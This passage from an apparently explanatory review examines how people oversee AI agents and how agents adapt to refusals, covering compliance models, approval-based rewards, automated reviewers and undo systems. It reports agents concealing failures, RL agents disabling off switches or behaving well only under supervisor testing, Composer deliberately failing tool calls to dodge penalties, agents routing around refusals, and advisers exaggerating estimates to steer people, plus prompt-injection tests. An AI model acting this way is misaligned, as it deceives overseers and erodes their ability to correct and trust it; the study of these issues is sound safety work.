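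As her confidence falls, she goes back to her own judgement. She then takes some biopsies that the machine advised against and sees that it was often right, so her confidence recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough. With the rates above, the cycle is endless whenever fewer than about 23 per cent of patients need a biopsy.

The opposite mistake is possible when the condition is common. If the machine is worse, a doctor who relies on it sees many necessary biopsies and none of the cases it missed. With the same rates, if more than about 44 per cent of patients need a biopsy, she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better.

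ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* stresses that repeated overrides do not prove that a person dislikes algorithms. They can also come from the person's work setting.

An overseer of agents gets one-sided feedback too. If she refuses every deletion after one bad experience, she gives the agent no chance to show that it has improved. Her feedback is also less complete than the doctor's, because an approved action can contain an error that nobody notices for months.

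Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite this endless hesitation to support their random model, because it explains why a person may follow a recommendation at one time and override it at another in the same state. But the hesitation does not make her decisions independent. Her belief changes a little with each result, so she is likely to alternate between long periods of trusting the machine and of overruling it.

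### Limited attention

Attention also links decisions, because an overseer who spends ten minutes on one request has less time for the rest. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person who chooses how much mental effort to put into a decision. The machine gives her accurate but sometimes incomplete information without any effort on her part.

In this model, the machine's information always improves the human's overall accuracy, but it can make some errors, such as false positives, more common. It can also lead her to work harder when she is already under the most strain, for example from time pressure or multitasking.

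Help that reduces an overseer's total errors may still increase losses if it leads her to make more of the expensive ones. Suppose that, per 100 proposals, she wrongly approves two and wrongly refuses ten without help, but wrongly approves four and wrongly refuses four with it. Her errors fall from 12 to eight. But if the company loses five times as much from a wrong approval as from a wrong refusal, its total loss rises from 20 to 24 times the loss from one wrong refusal.

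The expected gain in accuracy also depends on the machine's information being correct, and an agent's summary of its own work may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or produced reports that concealed failures.

### When the fallback gets worse

So far, the fallback has stayed the same however long the overseer works with the agent. But people who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her point by saying that the more a system can do by itself, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of the situation, which leaves them least prepared when they have to step in.

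They argue that this now applies to AI agents and that oversight "degrades the overseer". They draw on studies of prolonged AI use that report weaker critical thinking, loss of skill and less ability to notice anomalies. People who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills. Much of the research concerns related activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and some of it is preliminary. It therefore does not show how quickly someone overseeing agents would lose the ability to take over.

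*Verification Learning Theory* proposes that people learn to judge for themselves by checking, and that a genuine check teaches the same lesson whatever prompted it. An assistant that is always right prompts few checks, so people may learn less from it than from one that sometimes errs, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. This "accuracy paradox" is a prediction from a model, and the paper describes how to test it.

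Feedback may help people keep or improve their judgement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants learned how their decisions had turned out, the person and AI together tended to do somewhat better. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone when participants received this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause.

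As an overseer loses skill, the work she does after refusing a proposal becomes less valuable, and she becomes less able to recognise a bad proposal. Suppose an agent's proposal is worth 80 nine times out of ten and −200 the tenth time, and the overseer's own work was worth 60 before she had an agent. She approves every good proposal throughout.

| Stage | Bad proposals refused | Value of her own work | Compliance rate | Average result |
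|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | All | 60 | 90% | 78 |
| Later | Half | 20 | 95% | 63 |
| Much later | None | 20 | 100% | 52 |

By the last stage, her compliance rate has risen to 100 per cent, but she is doing worse than before she had the agent. The harm does not come from mixing two policies, since she now follows only the agent's.

She may not notice the decline. If she worked alone again, she would achieve only 20, so an average of 52 would look like a large improvement. Only a record of how well she worked before would reveal the loss. The same problem affects any experiment that asks some experienced users of agents to work unaided and treats their results as the status quo.

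## How agents adapt to being overridden

Overseers change as they work with agents, and agents can change too. Within a session, an agent can revise its plan after a refusal. During training, approvals and refusals can influence what it proposes in later sessions. Designers can also build an adviser that adjusts its advice in advance to account for the chance that people won't follow it.

### Within a session

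How well an agent recovers from a refusal depends partly on the information it receives with the refusal. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Qwen language models on customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telecom companies. A program, not a person, checked every action against formal rules and blocked any that broke one. In one condition, the agent learned only that its action had not run. In another, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

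| Model size (billions of parameters) | Tasks completed without checks | With bare refusals | With explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| 9 | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| 27 | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When refusals came with explanations, agents repeated blocked actions less often and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Four of the five models completed more tasks than with unexplained refusals, but the largest model completed fewer. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

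An explanation cannot help if the task requires something the rules never allow. In a second set of tests, agents were allowed to read data but not change it, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

Agents also have trouble when a user changes the task partway through. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new goal.

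The overseer may see little of this replanning. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a reviewer model in the code editor Cursor that blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines and explains each block to the agent. The agent can often then continue more safely on its own, and the user is interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations. Deployed agents sometimes pursue a refused goal by another route. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, if an agent persists, the software eventually prompts the user.

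An agent's training may affect how it responds to a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave six agents questions that the available documents could not answer. Three of them declined to answer in 24.4 per cent of cases with an ordinary search tool and in 83.7 per cent when the tool itself refused. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded "unknown" as an answer, declined in under 1 per cent. The lack of that reward is a plausible cause, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also rarely declined, even after a refusal (3.2 per cent).

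### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

The usual model of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the agent chooses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Random partial compliance, in which the human follows the agent's proposal with some probability and otherwise uses a fallback, is a special case. The function can also depend on the agent's whole policy, for example when a supervisor tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

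Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state. After an action, they move its estimate towards

reward + λ × estimated value of the next action

Langlois and Everitt apply this update to the action that was executed, so a refused action does not take the blame for what happened in its place. The algorithms differ in which next action they put into the formula:

| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Effect on what the agent learns |
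|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available | It ignores overrides |
| Virtual Sarsa | One chosen by the agent's own policy | It ignores overrides |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually executed | It allows for later overrides, but not for an override of the current action |
| Evolution strategies | None: the algorithm compares the total rewards of whole policies | It allows for all overrides |

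Suppose that in the database move the overseer approves every first step but only 90 per cent of second steps. Q-learning values switching first at +1, because the best next action is to copy the records. Empirical Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. Copying first is worth +1 under Q-learning and 0.9 under Empirical Sarsa. An agent trained with Q-learning therefore has no reason to prefer the safe order, while one trained with Empirical Sarsa learns to copy first.

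But an agent that learns to allow for overrides may also learn to avoid oversight. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in both it could work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work earned 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in each. Before the agent could do the task in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent received a reward of −3.

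| Algorithm | Where the agent chose to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

These averages follow from the rewards and a 10 per cent chance that the agent ended up in the place it had not chosen. An agent that always worked properly in reality would have averaged 1.8. Evolution strategies averaged more by producing a policy that behaved well only in the supervisor's test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

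Two further experiments show the same trade-off. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone, while the others disabled it. In another task, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its later actions would then be random. Only the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it. These random actions resemble random overrides, so an algorithm that gives the agent no reason to resist supervision may also leave it unprepared for partial compliance. Designers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by choosing, for each kind of intervention, whether the algorithm learns from the executed action or from the one the agent chose.

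### Whether this applies to language models

These results are not yet enough to predict how today's agents will behave. The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state, and the experiments used very small tasks. Developers usually train language-model agents instead with *policy-gradient* methods, which make actions more likely if they led to high rewards and less likely if they led to low ones.

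Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a task that mostly executed the actions the agent favoured least. REINFORCE earned −0.54 on average, the lowest of the five algorithms, while evolution strategies earned 0.55. They note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, but leave a precise description of its behaviour to future work.

How agents adapt may depend heavily on how developers record overrides. A language-model agent's log typically contains the action it proposed, followed by a message about the refusal. If training rewards or penalises the proposal itself, the refusal is part of the environment, like a locked door. Langlois and Everitt's reasoning implies that even Q-learning would then take refusals into account. Agents trained on such logs might therefore learn both to plan for refusals and to avoid them, but this is an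 inference from the theory, not an experimental finding.

### Approval as a reward

Some developers use people's decisions as the reward itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe this for Cursor's Tab model, which suggests changes as a programmer types. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

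0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. After training, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that increase is relative and the model had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, programmers accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

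Acceptance can be a crude measure of a suggestion's quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a rejection if the programmer does not accept a suggestion within ten seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to read a good suggestion therefore trains the model not to make similar ones.

Cursor also trains its programming agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

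Such rapid training is unusual. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), most coding-agent developers who use feedback take it from old logs and apply it in a later round of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on conversational models, uses predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only to select training examples. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) generates training conversations with a simulated user, modelled on how programmers reacted to agents in the SWE-chat data.

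Approvals are a useful reward only if they reflect quality. If *w* is again the share of wrong proposals, *h* the overseer's hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *f* − *w* × (*h* − *f*)

If *h* is greater than *f* and neither changes, the agent can raise its approval rate only by making fewer errors. But *h* and *f* depend partly on how the agent presents its proposals, so it can also gain approvals by making all of them, right or wrong, harder to object to.

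When overseers miss most errors, an agent may earn more reward by presenting its requests better than by making fewer dangerous ones. Suppose a developer rewarded approvals, one request in 100 was dangerous, and users refused 3 per cent of all requests and 13.6 per cent of dangerous ones, the latter being the rate among Anthropic's testers. Removing every dangerous request would raise the approval rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Better presentation that cut the refusal rate for harmless requests from 2.9 to 1.9 per cent would raise it by about one point.

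### How proposals drift

A hypothetical one-step task shows where such a reward can lead. An agent proposes which duplicate records to delete from a customer list. It can use a careful method, checking each match and listing its doubts, which makes the overseer more likely to object, or a quick method, skipping the checks and giving a confident summary. A correct deletion is worth 1, a wrong one −5, and a refused proposal 0.

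| | Careful method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Right proposals refused | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals refused | 80% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Average value per proposal | 0.81 | 0.16 |

At first the agent uses the quick method for 10 per cent of its proposals. Its developers then repeatedly retrain it to imitate the proposals that the overseer approved. Each round multiplies the odds of the quick method by 0.968/0.865, or about 1.12:

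| Rounds of training | Share of proposals using the quick method | Compliance rate | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 88% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 25% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 51% | 92% | 0.47 |
| 40 | 91% | 96% | 0.22 |

The overseer still judges each kind of proposal the same way, but the average value falls by about 70 per cent while her compliance rate rises. If she caught every error and refused nothing else, she would approve 95 per cent of careful proposals and 85 per cent of quick ones, and the same training would make the agent more careful.

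Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Its developers had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so it learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Both problems show that a language-model agent can learn to avoid situations in which it might receive a penalty. They are not evidence that Composer learned to mislead users, because they came from the way the developers had converted users' reactions into a reward.

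Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done, but this holds only for errors the users notice. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and some errors take much longer to appear. Checking whether an edit stays in the code gives users more time to find a mistake than relying on immediate approval, but a mistake they never find still counts as a success.

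### Advice that allows for being discounted

An agent can prepare for objections by doing better work. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 programming sessions with a language model in the user's role. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the original user had objected to, and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided them scored better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. The score counted both how much of the work the agent completed and how many messages the simulated user sent, so avoiding objections improved the score partly by design.

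An adviser can also change what it tells the person. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that wants a person's final estimate to match a target *r*. She combines her own first estimate, μ, with the adviser's recommendation, *S*, according to her trust in the adviser, *k*:

final estimate = (μ + *k* × *S*) / (1 + *k*)

The adviser can therefore reach its target by recommending

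*S* = *r* + (*r* − μ)/*k*

Suppose a manager expects a job to take four days, while the adviser estimates ten. If she gives both numbers equal weight (*k* = 1), she plans for seven days when the adviser honestly says ten, and for ten days when the adviser exaggerates and says 16.

Liu and Sinchaisri focus mainly on people who may also consult an AI assistant of their own. Suppose the manager's assistant would recommend six days, she trusts it as much as she trusts the adviser, and she has a 50 per cent chance of consulting it. The adviser's best recommendation is then about 17.2 days. No single recommendation can produce the right answer whether or not she consults the assistant, so she will plan for 10.6 days if she doesn't and 9.1 if she does.

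They tried a simpler adjustment in an experiment with 69 people, who made forecasts in the role of a city manager. The adjustment made the adviser's number wrong by the same amount as the personal assistant's, but in the opposite direction. Participants did not know about it. Their average error was 24.9 with adjusted advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging the two adjusted recommendations would have given exactly the right answer, but participants also relied on their own first forecasts. The researchers had calculated the adjustment from the true answers, which a real adviser would not have.

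Even if such adjustments make decisions more accurate, they are dishonest when the person takes the number as the adviser's real estimate. The adviser in the example says 16 days but believes 10. A colleague who trusted it completely would plan for 16. If the job takes 10 days, the manager will conclude that the adviser was badly wrong and may trust it less next time. If she cut the weight she gives its estimates from a half to a quarter, it would have to say 28 days for her to reach the same plan.

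The adjustment also removes the protection her scepticism provides. Suppose the adviser is wrong and the job takes seven days. Honest advice of ten would have led her to seven, but the adjusted advice leads her to ten. This defeats much of the purpose of overseeing an agent, because the overseer is there to correct its errors and cannot judge estimates it does not reveal.

Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser that is penalized for departing from a reference recommendation. They have practical costs in mind, but a designer could use such a penalty to encourage honesty by making the adviser's real estimate the reference. In the example without the assistant, a penalty of 0.25 times the squared departure would cut the exaggeration from six days to three. A larger penalty would reduce it further, but no finite penalty would eliminate it, so a designer who wants honest estimates has to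 rule out exaggeration altogether.

An agent can prepare for refusals without misleading anyone. For example, it can change its plan to copy the records before switching the database, in case the overseer refuses a step, and openly explain why. Compliance-aware advice can be just as open if the system also shows what it would recommend to someone who followed every step.

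## Designs that allow for partial compliance

The compliance-aware advice of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet comes from solving an altered task, in which each recommendation takes effect only with probability θ. Suppose that action *a* in state *s* earns an expected reward r(s, a) and leads to the possible next states with probabilities P(s, a). Let b(s) be what the person would do in that state without advice. The altered task has

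r′(s, a) = θ × r(s, a) + (1 − θ) × r(s, b(s))

P′(s, a) = θ × P(s, a) + (1 − θ) × P(s, b(s))

In the five-state medical example with λ = 0.5, reaching recovery is worth 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). A patient on the new drug recovers only if the doctor follows the algorithm's recommendation, which happens with probability θ. Otherwise the doctor mismanages the drug. Being on the new drug is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.5 × θ × 2, or 0.1 + θ. Being on the usual drug is worth 1, because the algorithm can recommend the doctor's own next step, which always leads to recovery. The algorithm should therefore recommend the new drug only if 0.1 + θ is greater than 1, which requires a compliance rate above 90 per cent.

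| Compliance rate | Compliance-aware advice for a new patient | Return | Return with full-compliance advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Usual drug | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 90% | Either | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 95% | New drug | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100% | New drug | 0.55 | 0.55 |

As expected of compliance-aware advice, the third column never falls below the status quo of 0.50.

Designers rarely know the compliance rate θ exactly, but Theorem 6.1 in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet shows that a lower bound is enough. The advice that is best at the lowest possible rate also has the best worst case across the whole range. In every state, this advice is at least as good as the doctor's own choice, even allowing for her later overrides, so greater compliance cannot make the result worse. For example, advice calculated for 92 per cent compliance returns 0.51 at that rate and up to 0.55 if she follows it more often.

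A low bound can rule out improvement. At 80 per cent, the algorithm would recommend the usual drug and give up any gain. A bound that is too high can leave the doctor worse off. If the designers assume 95 per cent compliance and her actual compliance is 80 per cent, her return is 0.46, below her status quo. Designers can easily overestimate compliance from an approval log, because it includes approvals of things the person would have done anyway.

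The method also requires designers to know what the person would do in every state the advice may lead to, and past records may not show this. The doctor never prescribed the new drug on her own, so her records cannot show how she would manage it, and the safety of the advice depends on how she would. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if designers can specify a range of plausible practices for each state, they can still efficiently calculate the advice with the best worst-case outcome. But designers who don't know her practice cannot simply have the algorithm recommend it, so the advice is no longer automatically guaranteed to do at least as well as the status quo.

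For an agent, b(s) is the fallback, so the guarantee does not protect an overseer who would otherwise have done the whole job herself. To protect her, designers would have to let the agent hand the task back before starting work.

Two recent models drop other simplifications. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) assigns a probability to each action the person might take, based on the recommendation and the situation. This can represent a driver who accelerates a little less than the car's assistant suggests, or an overseer who edits a command. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models apps that recommend daily treatments, where each recommendation can change the patient's willingness to follow later ones. For instance, a demanding recommendation may cause fatigue. Such models are more realistic, but designers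 have to learn more about each person to use them.

### Advice only where it matters

An algorithm does not need to recommend what a person is about to do anyway. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) model an algorithm that can either recommend an action or defer to the person in each state. Each recommendation carries a fixed penalty β, which represents the annoyance of an interruption. They prove that the algorithm then gives advice only where the best advice from that point on would improve the result by at least β, compared with leaving the person alone until the end. It therefore defers to experts who already do well and to people who would probably ignore it.

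The researchers tested this in a simple video game in which a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player went after stars and the other avoided walls. Both followed advice to climb steeply 70 per cent of the time and all other advice 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm advised the star collector mostly in the parts of the course with many walls, and it gave the wall avoider no advice in the part that was almost all walls.

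One of their algorithms learns the compliance rate by starting from full compliance, rather than a cautious lower bound, and lowering its estimate as it observes overrides. Its early advice may therefore do harm. If the game has *H* steps, *S* positions and *A* actions, the algorithm's advice falls short of the best by more than ε in at most on the order of *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² games. With about 20 steps, 140 positions and three actions, that is roughly 24 million games for a shortfall of one star, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, and the algorithm learned faster than a general-purpose one in the simulations, but a person working with an agent would not put up with even a thousand bad sessions.

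The chess assistant that Narayanan and colleagues built also chooses when to step in. It estimates a player's expected result if the assistant makes the next move and if the player does, with the player continuing alone in both cases, and steps in where the difference is largest. In simulations with 500,000 positions and one intervention in each, moves suited to the player improved on those of the chess engine Stockfish by over 2 per cent for weak players, but by only about 0.3 per cent for very strong ones.

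Detecting differences this small with real players would have taken tens of thousands of games. For their experiment with 20 people, the researchers therefore selected 100 positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points. The advantage was over 35 points for the weakest players and absent for the strongest. Because of this selection, the experiment does not show how much the assistant would help in an ordinary game. Each game also began after the assistant's move, so participants had no chance to refuse it.

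Deferring can mean that the agent leaves a step to the overseer, which keeps her in control but gives her more work, or that it takes the step without asking, which saves her time but removes her chance to catch an error. Designers who want fewer permission requests usually have the second meaning in mind, but the proofs by Chen and colleagues cover only the first.

### Approving plans and batches

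Approving a whole plan at once avoids half-finished work, but it helps only if people judge plans well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's steps, do both or do neither.

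This is how often the agent completed the task correctly:

| What participants could do | Task with a flawed plan | Task with a good plan | Task with a good plan but a likely error in execution | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Correct steps | 0% | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |
| Both | 13% | 82% | 22% | 56% |

The flawed plan put two actions into one step, so the agent left out a transaction. Some participants who could edit the plan fixed this. But participants also edited plans that needed no changes, and made them worse in all three tasks that started with a perfect plan. Correcting steps helped most in the last of the three tasks shown, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. The differences in the final column could be due to chance.

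Participation did not make people's trust more accurate either. In the three tasks with imperfect plans, participants' trust matched the plan's quality in at most 27 per cent of cases in any group. Letting people edit a plan is riskier than letting them only accept or reject it, because edits can introduce new errors. The agent was much weaker than today's, but the results still give reason not to assume that reviewing the plan is enough, since an agent can make errors when carrying out a good plan.

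Overseers can instead check the work in batches. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirmation at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with confirmation at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. A simple calculation shows what determines the best spacing. Suppose each step takes time *t* and goes wrong with probability *p*, and a check takes time *c* and finds every error, after which the agent redoes everything from the first error onwards. If the overseer checks after every *k* steps, checking takes c/k per step and repeated work about p × t × k/2. The total is lowest at

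k = √(2c/(p × t))

If each step takes one minute, each check takes 30 seconds and the error rate is 2 per cent, the reviewer should check about every seven steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, every 14 steps is enough. These intervals are based only on time, so they don't apply to a step that can't be repeated or reversed. The reviewer should check before such a step, wherever it falls in the batch. Each batch should also end at a point where the work could safely stop.

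Some companies already match an agent's safeguards to the risk of the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

### Undo and staged execution

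Approval of an action matters less if someone can undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for a complete undo: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever wants to restore that state can do so without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Researchers sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how well people can recover from their effects. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 fell into the most severe class, which includes any tool that sends content to outsiders. Such judgements are uncertain. When one of the researchers rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the original classification, and most of the others were more severe.

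Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file and someone else then changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the changes preserved both when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, deleting a database table the agent created also deletes any rows people have since added to it. An overseer who refuses a step the next morning may therefore do more harm by reversing the earlier steps than by leaving them in place.

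Knowing which actions are reversible does not necessarily reduce the number of requests either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent sessions. The rules would have led to 1,904 permission requests, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. They would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks, compared with 18 under the simpler rule, but all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

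Staged execution groups several changes so that they succeed or fail together. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS saves the state before each group of changes, and a separate agent uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse the group. In either system, a refusal could trigger a return to the last safe state instead of leaving the job half finished.

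This works only for effects that the system controls. The system can delay an email until every other step has succeeded, but it cannot recall one it has sent. Software for reversing agents' effects is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any form of rollback, and even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

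### Automated review

A second model can take over most approvals, as in the auto mode of Claude Code. Anthropic explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review, while most other actions go to a reviewer model. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those cases. Anthropic measured an early version:

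| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite their history.

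The low rate of mistaken blocks matters for long tasks. If the reviewer blocked a random 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, about 93 per cent of good 17-step plans would run without interruption. If an overseer approved a random 97 per cent of actions, just under 60 per cent would. An automated reviewer can therefore reduce the harm from half-finished work even if it catches no more errors than a person.

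In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the reviewer also caught many more than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it missed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943. People who approve almost everything add little to such a reviewer, although people with their own files at stake might add more.

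Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity, but several problems limit what it can show:

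- The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often, they would contain more serious harm per session overall. This is possible because they tend to run longer.
- Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution and type of work.
- The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded the harm.

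Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but outside organisations took part in some of its other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions on web pages and elsewhere could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the agent itself.

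Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approval requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully.

### Help with checking

People who do review an agent's work need to know where to look. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out decisions worth verifying. It divides the record of a session into requests, actions and responses, links the related ones and keeps a reference to the original evidence. A language model then uses this structure to list the decisions the user should confirm. Because the evidence includes the results of commands, it can contradict the agent's own account.

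The researchers tested the tool with eight language models on 100 real programming sessions. In each session, the user had objected to a decision the agent had made alone, and the models saw only the record of the session up to the objection. Without the tool, the models found at least one key piece of evidence about the decision in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. With it, all eight did better, but the range was still only 37 to 61 per cent. Longer records were harder for the models. Without the tool, the average for three of them fell from 67 per cent on the shortest third of records to 42 per cent on the longest third.

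Sun and colleagues also added the tool to OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, for five research tasks. In one, test data had leaked into training and made a method look better than it was. Codex reported the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. These were illustrative cases, not a controlled experiment, and nobody has shown that overseers make better decisions with the tool. Overseers might check the listed decisions more carefully but overlook the rest, as people do when an alarm they rely on stays silent.

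Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their study of hidden programming errors that users need help recognising when the evidence they have cannot support their conclusion. A tool that lists the agent's decisions provides only part of that help. For each decision, it would also have to suggest a test that could prove the agent wrong.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs, including one that asked people to decide first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

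AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes a later system by the same researchers that adapts to each person. It shows a full recommendation, gives a partial explanation or withholds the answer, depending on the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking problems through and the AI's confidence. In two experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. They made more accurate decisions with this system than with one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

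Before a few important decisions, the software could ask the overseer a short question, such as which folders a deletion should affect, and then compare her answer with the agent's command. She would save little time if she had to work out every step before seeing the agent's proposal.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but a general programming agent usually would not. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

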